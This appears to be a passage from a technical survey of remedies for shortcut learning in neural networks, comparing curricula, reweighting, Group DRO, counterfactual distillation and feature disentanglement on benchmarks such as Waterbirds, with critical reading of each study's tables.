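About 240 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds have a background that suggests the wrong label. If the images are sorted from easiest to hardest and all of these fall in the hardest tenth, the background predicts the label perfectly for the first 90% of the curriculum. During that period, the background's weight in the linear model would keep growing because no example would reduce it.

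A reverse curriculum would start with the hardest tenth, about 480 images. Half of these would be exceptions, whose background doesn't match their label, so the subset would be balanced by accident. But mislabelled images also have a high loss, so they would be concentrated in the same subset.

Zhou and Wu (2021), in *Which Samples Should be Learned First*, describe a similar trade-off. They recommend favouring easy examples when many labels are wrong and hard ones when the training set has too many easy examples. Their hard-first category includes Just Train Twice, which gives more weight to the examples that a first model got wrong. A dataset with both a shortcut and wrong labels meets both conditions, and a difficulty score alone doesn't distinguish exceptions to the shortcut from mislabelled examples.

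The claim that training on easy examples first strengthens shortcuts is an inference from how people score difficulty. The large studies of example order did not test it directly, because they used data without a planted shortcut and measured ordinary accuracy.

### Tests of ordering on ordinary data

The largest of these studies, *When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur, 2020), trained more than 25,000 networks on four image collections. It scored an image as easy if networks that had not trained on it usually classified it correctly. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs, it tried 180 schedules that differed in how much data the network started with and how quickly the rest was added. It ran each schedule with the easy images first, with the hard images first, and in random order. The random version shows whether any benefit comes from the order or just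 from a growing training set.

Many schedules beat the average ordinary training run. But the best of 180 schedules will look good partly by luck, so for a fair comparison the team trained 540 ordinary networks, divided them into 180 groups of three and took the best group average. No curriculum was significantly better than that, and the best average on CIFAR-10 came from a random order.

Easy-first training did help when training was very short (1,760 or 352 steps instead of 17,600) and when some labels were wrong, which the researchers tested by shuffling 20% to 80% of the labels in CIFAR-100. At noise levels of 20% and 60%, the best schedules never used the noisy examples. On Waterbirds, a schedule that left out the hardest fifth of the images could leave out every waterbird on land.

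Wu and colleagues also recorded when networks learned each image, and found that networks of similar design learned the images in much the same order even when the images were shuffled during training. Showing easy images first did not change that order, but showing hard images first made networks learn the hard ones sooner. An easy-first curriculum may have little effect because networks trained by gradient descent already learn easy examples first.

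In *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied the same question in language models. They trained three models on the same 20,000 mathematics problems and changed only the order. The table gives accuracy when they ordered the problems by the number of reasoning steps needed. GSM8K contains school arithmetic, and MATH contains harder competition problems.

| Model | GSM8K, random | GSM8K, few steps first | GSM8K, many steps first | MATH, random | MATH, few steps first | MATH, many steps first |
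|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 53.5% | 54.3% | 56.1% | 21.7% | 25.8% | 19.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4% | 59.8% | 65.6% | 18.8% | 16.4% | 17.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62.5% | 60.4% | 70.9% | 18.6% | 21.9% | 20.3% |

Starting with long problems gave the best results for all three models on GSM8K, but for none of them on MATH. The better order also depended on the measure of difficulty. Across three models and five test sets, easy-first order beat hard-first order in 6 of 15 comparisons when difficulty meant the number of steps, and in 11 of 15 when it meant how low a probability the model assigned to the text.

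Each test used 512 problems, so a score near 60% has a margin of error of about four points. The gap of more than ten points between Llama's two orders on GSM8K is too large to be sampling error, but many of the other differences could be. In Jia and colleagues' results, Mistral-7B did worse on MATH under all eight orders based on problem difficulty than with shuffled data, which contradicts their claim that ordering by difficulty consistently beats shuffling.

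Neither study rules out an effect on shortcuts, which average accuracy can hide.

### Progressive Data Expansion

A curriculum against shortcuts has to sort examples by something other than difficulty. Progressive Data Expansion, or PDE, the method that Deng and colleagues derived from their theorem about core and cue strength, sorts them by group:

1. Divide the training set into groups by label and spurious feature.
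2. Draw the same number of examples at random from every group, as many as the smallest group contains. These form the warm-up set.
3. Train on the warm-up set for a fixed number of passes.
4. Add a few random examples from the rest of the training set, train for several more passes, and repeat.
5. Keep the version of the network with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data.

The smallest group in Waterbirds, waterbirds on land, has 56 images. The warm-up set contains 56 images from each of the four groups, or 224 of the 4,795 images (4.7%). The network trains on these for 140 passes. Then the method adds ten images after every ten passes and trains at a lower learning rate. All the added images come from the other three groups, because the warm-up set already contains every waterbird on land.

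The warm-up set is balanced, so in the theoretical model the gradient towards the background cue is zero. Balancing protects only against the cue that defines the groups. A set of 224 photographs can easily contain other accidental patterns, and the network trains on each photograph 140 times.

PDE meets the formal conditions of the original definition of a curriculum, which Wang and colleagues quote in their survey. The variety of the training data must increase, no example may lose weight, and the last stage must use the whole training set. None of these conditions concerns difficulty. The survey also describes an earlier curriculum that went from easy, imbalanced data to hard, balanced data, whereas PDE moves from balanced to imbalanced data.

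The main test compared PDE with standard training, with training on the warm-up set alone, and with GroupDRO, the method of Sagawa and colleagues that gives more weight to groups with a high loss. CivilComments is a collection of online comments in which the task is to recognise toxic ones, and mentions of demographic groups are the cue. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA hair colour | CivilComments |
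|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.0% | 45.0% | 58.2% |
| Warm-up set alone | 86.9% | 86.1% | 64.7% |
| GroupDRO | 86.7% | 86.3% | 69.4% |
| PDE | 90.3% | 91.0% | 71.5% |

PDE had lower average accuracy than standard training on all three datasets. On Waterbirds, it averaged 92.4%, compared with 97.1% for standard training. Another method, which retrains the last layer on validation data, had higher worst-group accuracy than PDE on Waterbirds, at 92.9%, but not on the other two datasets.

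Deng and colleagues report an average gain of 2.8 points over the best earlier method, but the gains over GroupDRO in their results are 3.6, 4.7 and 2.1 points, an average of 3.5. Part of PDE's lead on Waterbirds comes from random alterations of the training images, which helped PDE and slightly hurt GroupDRO. Without them, PDE scored 88.9%, a lead of 2.2 points.

PDE also trained about ten times as fast as GroupDRO on Waterbirds. GroupDRO needs a small learning rate because it samples the rare images so often that, at a higher rate, the network fits them before it has seen much of the common groups. With PDE's learning rate and weight penalty, GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy fell to 77.3%.

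PDE needs group labels. To find the 56 waterbirds on land, someone has to check the background of every waterbird. PDE can't start if nobody has identified the cue. It also can't start if the cue matches the label in every example, because the smallest group is then empty.

### Order or balance?

Most of PDE's improvement comes from the balance of its warm-up data. On Waterbirds, training on the 224 warm-up images alone raised worst-group accuracy from 70.0% to 86.9%, which is 16.9 of the 20.3 points that PDE gained over standard training. Training on the warm-up data alone accounted for 41.1 of the 46.0 points gained on CelebA and about half the gain on CivilComments, though the CivilComments result varied widely between runs.

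The rest of the gain appears after the warm-up. PDE's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 86.0% at the end of that stage to 90.3% in the final version. The added data seems unlikely to explain this increase, because there was very little of it. The published schedule and the average stopping point imply that the selected network had trained on only about 270 images, less than 6% of the training set. On CelebA, the average run stopped soon after the first 50 images were added to the warm-up set of 5,548, yet worst-group accuracy rose from 87.8% to 91.0%.

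The lower learning rate is another possible cause of the improvement. When Deng and colleagues kept the original rate during the expansion on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 85.4%, no better than after the warm-up. Three lower rates gave 89.4% to 90.3%. A run that lowered the rate without adding any images would show how much the new images contribute.

The best evidence that the order of training data matters comes from artificial data in which the cue matched the label in 98% of examples and was five times as strong as the core feature. Standard training had a worst-group accuracy of zero. A warm-up followed by all the remaining data at once reached 74.2%, and a warm-up followed by gradual additions reached 93.0%. If the gradual version continued to the full dataset, as the algorithm specifies, all three networks ended with the same training data, and the differences in accuracy came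 from the schedule.

How the warm-up continues to influence later training is less certain. Deng and colleagues credit momentum, a running average of past gradients that many optimisers use to choose the next step:

$$g_{t+1} = \gamma\, g_t + (1-\gamma)\,\nabla L.$$

After $k$ more steps, the average from the warm-up keeps only $\gamma^k$ of its weight. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value used in the experiments on artificial data, less than 2% would remain after the 40 or so steps between the first and second additions on Waterbirds. The network's weights keep what it has learned for much longer. On the artificial data, clearing the momentum after the warm-up lowered PDE's worst-group accuracy by only half a point. But on Waterbirds, clearing it made accuracy fall quickly, so momentum may matter more in the first steps after the switch than this calculation suggests.

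### REFORM: rationales, verdicts, then rewards

A curriculum can also change the training objective in stages without sorting the data. Wang and colleagues include such methods in their broadest definition of a curriculum, in which each stage may change the loss, the task or the size of the model. Developers of multimodal models often train this way, first teaching the model to imitate written reasoning and then training it with rewards.

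In *Cultivating Forensic Reasoning for Generalizable Multimodal Manipulation Detection*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a model called REFORM in three stages to detect manipulated news. Given a photograph and a caption, REFORM has to decide whether either is fake, name the kind of manipulation and mark any altered face. The team argues that a model trained only on verdicts will fit superficial traces, and that learning the reasons for a verdict should transfer better to new sources.

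REFORM was trained on ROM, a collection of 704,456 image and caption pairs from five news outlets. A larger model, given the correct label for each pair, generated a rationale for it. REFORM has one decoder for the verdict and another for the rationale, and both use the same internal representation.

In the first stage, most of the model stays frozen while the rationale decoder and a small set of additional inputs learn to reproduce the written rationales. In the second, the whole model learns to produce rationales and verdicts together. An extra loss links the two:

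$$\max\{0,\; \eta - \cos(v_R, v_A)\},$$

where $v_R$ and $v_A$ summarise the model's internal representations of the rationale and the answer. The best setting was $\eta = 0$, which penalises the model only if the two point in opposing directions. This is a weak link.

The third stage is reinforcement learning. The model earns rewards for a correct verdict, an accurate box around the altered face, the right format, and agreement between its rationale and its verdict. A small language model checks the agreement by predicting which manipulation the rationale describes.

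Zhang and colleagues added the parts one at a time. The table gives accuracy averaged over all five outlets after training on material from only one:

| Training | Trained on *The New York Times* | Trained on *The Guardian* |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 84.9% | 72.2% |
| With rationales | 87.8% | 74.7% |
| With the link between them | 87.8% | 75.7% |
| With reinforcement learning | 88.2% | 81.5% |

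The rationales clearly helped, and so did reinforcement learning when the training data came from *The Guardian*. Most of the gain from reinforcement learning came from the reward for correct verdicts, which raised accuracy from 76.0% to 80.8%. Adding the agreement reward at the end raised it from 80.9% to 81.5%. These comparisons support using the components but not the order of the stages, because the team did not train with the stages rearranged or merged.

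The results also don't show that REFORM reaches its verdicts by reasoning. The verdict decoder doesn't take the generated rationale as input, so turning off rationale generation doesn't change any verdict. Learning to write rationales may still have improved the representation that both decoders share. When a much smaller model wrote the training rationales, accuracy fell by only 0.8 points. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, but the drop would also be small if the exact content of the rationales mattered little.

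The agreement reward has a similar weakness. The checking model could identify the manipulation from the training rationales with more than 99% accuracy, presumably because their writer had seen the label and stated it. A stock paragraph for each kind of manipulation would therefore pass the check, whatever the photograph showed. The training rationales were not just templates, since people who audited 350 examples found that they covered about 84% of the real visual evidence. But the audit did not include the rationales that REFORM itself wrote.

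REFORM's tests across news outlets are better evidence of how it handles unfamiliar data than its F1 score on MMFakeBench, a set of misinformation examples from other sources. It scored 74.9% on the validation set, against 51.8% for the best competing model, but this gap overstates its advantage. REFORM's accuracy was lower, at 64.7% against 71.4%. The published precision and recall suggest that its F1 covers only the fake class, while the competitors' scores average both classes. About 70% of the items are fake, so a model that called everything fake would score 82% on F1 for the fake class alone.

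### BusterX++: rewards without imitation

In *BusterX++*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2025) train a model without the imitation stage. The model detects generated images and videos, writing its reasoning before its answer. They argue that a fake can have many valid explanations, that human annotators describe the same fake differently, and that another model's explanations may be justifications written after the fact. A model that imitates such text may learn how a forensic explanation sounds without learning to find the evidence.

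One experiment tested a staged curriculum on Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about four billion parameters. One version first learned to imitate 10,000 explanations from a much larger model and then went through reinforcement learning. The other went straight to reinforcement learning, for the same number of steps. The reward depended on the answer, the format and the length of the response, but not on the quality of the reasoning. The test set had 1,000 items of each kind, and every fake in it had fooled at least three of five experts.

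| Training | Real images | Fake images | Real videos | Fake videos | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 64.4% | 59.7% | 90.8% | 63.5% | 69.6% |
| Imitation, then rewards | 84.2% | 63.6% | 93.4% | 70.1% | 77.8% |
| Rewards only | 85.4% | 76.3% | 90.5% | 74.8% | 81.8% |

Skipping imitation improved the overall result by four points, mostly because the model caught more fake images. With 4,000 test items, the choice of items is unlikely to explain that difference. The comparison doesn't show how much results vary between training runs.

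The cause is harder to establish. The model without imitation kept a higher entropy throughout training, meaning its responses were less predictable. Wen and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that this left it freer to explore. Entropy can't show whether the reasoning depends on the image, since it also stays high during template collapse.

The explanations may have been poor. The team kept only those that ended in the right answer, but on a question with two possible answers, a teacher that guesses will often be right. A model from the same family with 122 billion parameters scored 55.6% on the test set. The teacher was larger and may have been better, and the training items may have been easier, but some of the retained explanations probably justified lucky guesses. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against imitating this set of explanations than against imitation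 in general.

Experts also checked the final model's reasoning. For 87 of 100 correctly identified fakes, a majority agreed that the flaws it cited were visible. This is encouraging, but the experts didn't judge the version that had started with imitation, so the check can't show that skipping imitation made the explanations more faithful.

The results of the two projects are compatible. REFORM's experiments show that training with rationales works better than training with verdicts alone, but they don't include reinforcement learning without rationales. The BusterX++ experiments make that comparison, with a base model that could already write out its reasoning, whereas REFORM started from a much smaller vision model that had to learn to write rationales from examples. Imitation also shapes a shared representation in REFORM, while in BusterX++ it shapes the text that leads to the answer,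 where stock phrasing can do more harm.

BusterX++ has the better evidence about staging because its experiment removes a stage while keeping the number of reward steps fixed. Neither project tested its model on data in which a known cue pointed to the wrong answer, so better accuracy on new outlets or generators could come from relying less on shortcuts or from learning more of the useful traces.

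### VC-OPD: a warm start, then counterfactual images

*VC-OPD* (Feng, October 2026) trains a small student model to solve visual reasoning problems, such as geometry, charts and counting, by learning from a larger teacher. It keeps a short first stage in which the student imitates the teacher's worked answers, mainly to learn the format and to avoid producing useless text in the next stage. The next stage uses counterfactual images to decide which words matter.

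The student then generates its own answers, and the teacher evaluates them token by token. If the teacher assigns a token a higher probability than the student did, training makes that token more likely. Ordinary distillation of this kind treats "therefore" and "40 degrees" alike, although only "40 degrees" has to be read from the picture.

To separate them, the teacher evaluates the same answer again with a damaged copy of the image, in which 60% of the patches are missing. The difference for the word $y_t$ is

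$$\Delta_t = \log p(y_t \mid \text{original image}) - \log p(y_t \mid \text{damaged image}),$$

where both probabilities also take account of the question and the preceding words. A smooth function turns $\Delta_t$ into a weight between 0 and 1, and a final step rescales the weights so that they average 1 over the answer.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the teacher gives "40" a probability of 0.6 with the original image and 0.06 with the damaged one, and gives "therefore" 0.5 both times. Then $\Delta$ is 2.3 for "40" and 0 for "therefore". With a threshold of 1 and a temperature of 0.5, the weights are 0.93 and 0.12. If these were the only two words, rescaling would make the weights 1.77 and 0.23, so "40" would count almost eight times as much as "therefore".

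Feng tested the two stages separately, with a student of three billion parameters and a teacher of seven billion. The table gives average accuracy on seven sets of problems:

| Second stage | Without warm start | With warm start |
|---|---|---|
| All words count equally | 46.6% | 47.4% |
| Words weighted by dependence on the image | 47.7% | 48.9% |

Each part helped by about a point, with or without the other. The imitation stage was useful here, unlike in BusterX++. In the second stage, the VC-OPD student still receives word-by-word guidance from the teacher it first imitated, while BusterX++ has only a reward for the result.

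With a 32-billion-parameter teacher, average accuracy across the seven problem sets rose from 51.0% with ordinary distillation to 53.9%. More than 60% of that improvement came from one set of geometry problems, on which accuracy rose from 45.1% to 57.6%. Accuracy on the other six sets rose by about 1.3 points on average.

The results depended on the kind of counterfactual image. Blurring the original image or masking one large region worked nearly as well as removing 60% of the patches, and removing every patch helped less. Replacing the original with an unrelated image reduced accuracy to 44.4%, below ordinary distillation. Feng suggests that an unrelated image adds evidence of its own, so the comparison no longer measures what the original contributed.

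Feng acknowledges that the weighting can also neglect words that organise the reasoning but don't depend on the image. A word that the teacher inferred from a shortcut, such as the background, would still receive a high weight, because the missing patches remove both the bird and the background. The method can discourage answers that ignore the image, but it could discourage reliance on a particular cue only if the counterfactual image changed that cue alone.

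## How the remedies compare

Counterfactual data and staged curricula are two of several remedies for shortcut learning. Most of the others leave the training examples unchanged and adjust either how much each one counts or the training objective. The remedies also differ in what the developer must know about the shortcut before training, which often determines whether a remedy can be used.

### Six alternatives

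Resampling trains the network on examples from rare groups more often, while reweighting multiplies their loss. Weighting each example by $1/n_g$, where $n_g$ is the size of its group, gives all groups equal influence. In Waterbirds, each of the 56 images of waterbirds on land would then count about 21 times as much as an average image. The background no longer predicts the label in the weighted data, but the network still trains on the same 56 images and can memorise them.

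Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, minimises the average loss of whichever group does worst:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

Sagawa and colleagues train on all groups at once and raise a group's weight while its loss is high. A small group with low loss therefore gets little extra weight. A large network can memorise every group, and once all the training losses are near zero, reweighting has little left to improve. The method therefore needs either early stopping or a strong penalty on large network weights.

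Invariant risk minimisation uses environments, which are sets of training data collected under different conditions, such as in different hospitals. It looks for a representation $\Phi$ of the input for which the same final classifier is the best one in every environment. The practical version from Arjovsky and colleagues adds a penalty to the loss $R^e$ of each environment:

$$\min_\Phi \sum_e \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{dw} R^e(w\,\Phi)\Big|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right].$$

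The derivative is zero if rescaling the output would not improve the fit in that environment. A cue incurs the penalty only if its best multiplier changes between environments. With data from two hospitals, the penalty therefore does not discourage the model from using a bias that is equally strong at both.

Just Train Twice uses no group labels during training. The developer trains one network briefly, then trains a second with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. If the first network relied on backgrounds, its errors will include many waterbirds on land. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) warns that such stand-ins for group labels may also reflect ordinary difficulty or noise.

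Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) is based on the assumption that a network trained in the standard way has learned the core feature but gives it too little weight in the last layer. The developer freezes all the other layers and retrains the last one on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group, preferably images not used in the original training. The layer experiments by Tsoy and Konstantinov support this assumption for pretrained networks, since most of the failure to use core features arose in the last layer.

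Feature disentanglement divides the network's internal representation into two parts. The network predicts the label from $z_1$ and the cue from $z_2$, and a penalty discourages statistical dependence between them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{cue}}\right) + \lambda\, D(z_1, z_2).$$

An adversarial variant keeps one shared representation. A second classifier learns to predict the cue from it, while the rest of the network learns to make that classifier fail.

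The table compares what these methods need with the needs of Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD):

| Remedy | Needed for training | Needed to choose settings | Usable if cue and label always agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling or reweighting | Group label for every example | Validation set with group labels | No |
| Group DRO | Group label for every example | Validation set with group labels | No |
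| Invariant risk minimisation | Environments in which the cue's strength differs | Validation data in which the cue is weaker or absent | No |
| Just Train Twice | Ordinary labels only | Validation set with group labels | No |
| Last-layer retraining | Small balanced set with group labels | Validation set with group labels | No |
| Feature disentanglement | Cue label for every example | Ordinary validation data may be enough | No |
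| CFKD | Image generator and a teacher | The teacher's judgements | Yes |

Progressive Data Expansion, the curriculum that starts with a balanced subset, needs the same group labels as Group DRO.

### A comparison with very few exceptions

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, April 2026) compares CFKD with Group DRO, DFR and two methods from the ClArC family. Delzer and Bender also wrote the 2025 CFKD paper. On the five tasks the two papers share, the 2026 accuracies before and after CFKD match the 2025 figures to the decimal. The study therefore appears to report the same CFKD runs again, so it is a wider comparison by the method's developers, not an independent check.

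The ClArC methods start from a direction $v$ in the network's internal representation that separates images with the cue from images without it. P-ClArC moves every representation $a$ to the same position along that direction,

$$a \;\rightarrow\; a - v v^\top (a - \bar z),$$

where $\bar z$ is the average for images without the cue. RR-ClArC leaves the representation alone and adds a penalty, $(\nabla_a f \cdot v)^2$, which grows if the output $f$ changes along $v$.

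For every dataset except the follicles, Delzer and Bender added to the 2025 paper's symmetric version an asymmetric one, in which the cue was evenly split in one class and had the same value in 98% of the other. In both versions, each rare group had eight training images and two validation images. All the networks were ResNet-18s trained from random starting weights.

The next table gives the average of the four group accuracies when every method that needs group labels received the true ones:

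| Task and cue | Untreated | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, background brightness (symmetric) | 51.1% | 94.5% | 79.6% | 78.6% | 61.3% | 52.1% |
| Squares (asymmetric) | 68.1% | 91.5% | 92.4% | 85.2% | 77.1% | 73.9% |
| Smiling, watermark opacity (symmetric) | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% | 65.9% | 56.3% | 57.5% |
| Smiling (asymmetric) | 59.4% | 86.6% | 80.5% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 58.2% |
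| Blond hair, gender (symmetric) | 72.7% | 79.1% | 74.5% | 74.4% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
| Blond hair (asymmetric) | 76.2% | 87.2% | 78.6% | 77.1% | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| Tumour, hospital (symmetric) | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% | 72.1% | 72.6% | 63.2% |
| Tumour (asymmetric) | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.1% | 81.5% | 81.0% | 81.8% |
| Follicle type, size | 72.5% | 83.9% | 79.8% | 76.6% | 79.2% | 82.7% |

CFKD came first in six of the nine rows and second in two, so Delzer and Bender call it the most consistent method. Its mean accuracy over the nine rows is 84.1%, compared with 78.9% for RR-ClArC and 71.3% for Group DRO. Its lead is smaller for the worst group, with a mean of 63.4% compared with 60.5% for RR-ClArC. It came first on that measure in only four rows. On the asymmetric tumour data, its worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender looked at the edited tissue images but could not tell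 what had gone wrong, because judging such edits takes a pathologist.

The conditions suited CFKD because it can make new examples for the rare groups. Its teacher was again a network trained on balanced data, so CFKD drew on information from outside the scarce training data.

DFR used only 32 images for retraining on every task except the follicles. These came from the training set, and the network usually classified them all correctly already, so there was almost no loss to learn from. On the follicles, DFR used 93 images per group, the network started at 81.6% accuracy on them, and DFR came second. Group DRO had a similar problem because Delzer and Bender applied it to networks that had already finished standard training.

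In Delzer and Bender's own set-up, CFKD retrained only the last layer, yet it raised accuracy on the symmetric squares from 51.1% to 94.5%. The earlier layers must therefore have contained enough information about the core feature, so DFR must also have done badly on the squares because it lacked suitable images. Delzer and Bender suggest instead that it did badly because it changes only the last layer.

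### Finding the groups and choosing the model

True group labels are rarely available, so Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison with labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis, which groups similar attribution maps. This worked well for the squares. For the symmetric smiling data, it assigned 30 images to the rare group of unsmiling faces with a bold watermark, but only 20% of them belonged there. For blond hair, it gave no usable labels because the maps tended to cluster by background colour instead of gender. Automatic clustering almost never worked, and Delzer and Bender had to draw most of the clusters by hand. They left out four of the nine datasets for lack of good labels.

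Even with correct labels, two validation images per rare group are too few to choose between models. Classifying one more of them correctly raises the average group accuracy by 12.5 percentage points. A model that classifies 40% of the images in each of two rare groups correctly has a $0.4^4 \approx 2.6\%$ chance of getting all four rare validation images right. If a developer tries 100 such models with independent errors, the chance that at least one gets all four right is more than 90%.

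Searching over many settings can therefore lower a method's test score. On the follicles, the P-ClArC model with the best validation score reached 76.6% on the test data. A model that differed in one setting would have reached 81.1%, moving P-ClArC from last place among the five methods to third. RR-ClArC has more settings and lost more. With the automatic labels, the chosen model scored 57.0% on the symmetric smiling data, although another of the top twenty candidates would have come close to the 68.7% reached with true labels. Group DRO and DFR had few settings to tune, which probably made their results more stable.

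CFKD avoided this problem by using the teacher's judgements to decide when to stop, so part of its lead may come from better model selection. Comparing all the methods with the same large, balanced validation set would show how much of the lead this explains.

### Disentanglement with and without rebalancing

Müller and Berens (2026) used far more data in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*. They trained networks to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with line thickness as the cue; to find fluid around the lungs in X-rays, with the patient's sex as the cue; and to find drusen (deposits under the retina) in eye scans, with a cue they planted by filtering out a narrow band of spatial frequencies. The cue agreed with the label in 95% of the training images but only 5% of the images in the hardest test.

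They tried the adversarial method and three measures of dependence, each with and without rebalancing, which repeated examples from the rare groups. The table gives the AUC on the hardest test, averaged over five runs:

| Penalty | Digits | Digits, rebalanced | X-rays | X-rays, rebalanced | Eye scans | Eye scans, rebalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
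| Adversarial | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Distance correlation | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Rebalancing alone produced most of the improvement. Müller and Berens recommend combining it with distance correlation, a measure that is zero only if $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent. But the combination beat rebalancing alone by only 0.01 on the digits and the X-rays. Its lead was clear only on the eye scans, where the results of rebalancing alone also varied widely between runs (standard deviation 0.09).

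Distance correlation helped little on the X-rays until the team rebalanced the data. One likely reason is that the label and the cue are themselves correlated in skewed data, so $z_1$ and $z_2$ cannot both predict their targets well and be independent. Rebalancing removes that conflict. The mutual information penalty worked without rebalancing, but took 52 minutes to train on the X-rays, compared with 3 minutes for distance correlation and rebalancing together.

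Maximum mean discrepancy may have performed poorly because of how Müller and Berens used it. They suspect that the measure is sensitive to the distribution of the features. A more basic problem is that their formula compares the distribution of $z_1$ with that of $z_2$, and two variables can have the same distribution and still depend on each other completely. The penalty would be about zero even if $z_2$ were a copy of $z_1$.

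The penalties changed what the networks encoded. In the X-ray networks, a simple classifier could recover the patient's sex from $z_1$ with 85% accuracy after standard training, 67% after rebalancing, and 54% after rebalancing with a distance correlation penalty. The last two networks had almost the same AUC, so the one trained with rebalancing alone evidently encoded more about sex without relying on it much more than the other did.

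The benefit also depended on the strength of the cue. On the digits, no method helped much until the cue agreed with the label in more than 85% of the training images. At 98%, the best methods raised the AUC by 0.25 to 0.30.

### Several shortcuts at once

All these comparisons involve one known cue. When a dataset contains several cues, removing one can make a model worse on some groups. Li and colleagues named this the Whac-a-Mole effect in 2023 and tested it on UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object predict the type of car. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains the effect with a linear classifier.

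In this model, each feature that is right with probability $\rho$ adds $s = \ln\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$ to the score when it points to the correct label and subtracts $s$ when it points to the wrong one. The classifier is right if the total is positive. Suppose that the core feature is right 90% of the time, the background 95% and a watermark 80%, so their strengths are 2.20, 2.94 and 1.39. The table gives the totals for images whose core feature points to the correct label:

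| Misleading cues in the image | No remedy | Watermark neutralised | Background neutralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.53 | 5.14 | 3.58 |
| Background | 0.64 | −0.75 | 3.58 |
| Watermark | 3.76 | 5.14 | 0.81 |
| Both | −2.13 | −0.75 | 0.81 |

Neutralising the watermark makes the classifier fail on images with a misleading background and a helpful watermark. The classifier relies on the background no more than before, but the watermark no longer helps the core feature outweigh it. Neutralising the background instead lets the classifier get every group right, because the core feature is stronger than the remaining watermark. Alavi proves that neutralising more cues never lowers worst-group accuracy in this model, although it can lower accuracy on individual groups. The smallest sufficient remedy neutralises the strongest cues first and stops when the core feature outweighs all the remaining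 cues together.

Simulations of the linear model agreed with the theory in 99.4% of cases when every training example had been edited. When half were left unedited, only 35% of the predicted losses occurred. Alavi reports the same pattern of gains and losses in deep networks that learned to tell cats from dogs with four planted cues. Real networks can also learn a new cue once an old one stops working, which the theory does not account for. *MiMu* (2025), a method for removing several shortcuts from transformers, leaves open how the shortcuts interact.

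The same model shows how many bad edits a counterfactual dataset can tolerate. A bad edit changes the core feature but keeps the old label. If $p$ is the reliability of the core feature and $R$ is the summed strength of the cues that remain, every group is still right as long as the share of bad edits is below

$$\delta^* = \frac{p - \sigma(R)}{2p - 1}, \qquad \sigma(R) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-R}}.$$

In the example, the limit is 12.5% if the watermark remains and 50% if no cue remains. The limit can fall to zero when the remaining cues and the original core feature are perfectly reliable in training. In one simulation of that case, a single bad edit among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero.

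Alavi's own method uses a model's mistakes to propose edits and keeps those that most change the model's output. Given a ready-made library of exact edits, it beat methods that use group labels on both Waterbirds and UrbanCars. With edits from an image generator, it beat standard training on five of six benchmarks but did worse than with exact edits, so the quality of the edits still limits the method.

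### When the answer is a number

Groups are easy to define when a model classifies two kinds of bird, but not when it predicts a continuous value such as temperature. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut to Nowhere*, illustrate the difference with a rotated digit whose background colour is correlated with a certain range of angles. A network's error grew gradually as the angle moved away from the usual range for that colour. In a matching classification task, the network was either right or wrong almost everywhere.

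They divide the target into narrow bins and count the examples $n_{(b,a)}$ for each bin $b$ and cue value $a$. Weighting by the inverse of these counts gives enormous weight to a bin with one or two examples. The team therefore borrows counts from similar cue values:

$$\tilde n_{(b,a)} = \sum_{a'} K_{aa'}\, n_{(b,a')}.$$

Suppose one camera took 2 photographs at a given temperature and a similar camera took 40. With $K$ values of 0.7 and 0.3, the first camera's count becomes $0.7 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 40 = 13.4$, so its photographs get about a seventh of the weight that the raw count would give them. A second factor smooths the counts over neighbouring temperatures. One version of the method compares cameras by the temperatures they recorded, and the other by how the network represents their photographs.

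The table gives the average error, so lower is better:

| Task and cue | Standard | Inverse-frequency weights | Square root of those weights | Similar targets | Similar features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age from a face, race | 7.39 | 8.42 | 7.31 | 7.30 | 7.22 |
| Temperature from a photograph, camera | 3.68 | 4.25 | 3.53 | 3.54 | 3.56 |
| Poverty index from a satellite image, country | 0.504 | 0.522 | 0.512 | 0.486 | 0.488 |
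| Running time of a program in milliseconds, language | 268.7 | 253.7 | 248.2 | 243.4 | 250.5 |

Full reweighting did worse than standard training on three of the four tasks. The new methods improved results on all four, but taking the square root of the ordinary weights did about as well on temperature and nearly as well on age. The new methods' advantage was larger where data were sparse. For combinations of language and running time with fewer than 20 training examples, the version based on features cut the error from 529.8 to 429.0 milliseconds. Like Group DRO, the method needs a label for the cue in every training example.

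### Directing a robot's attention

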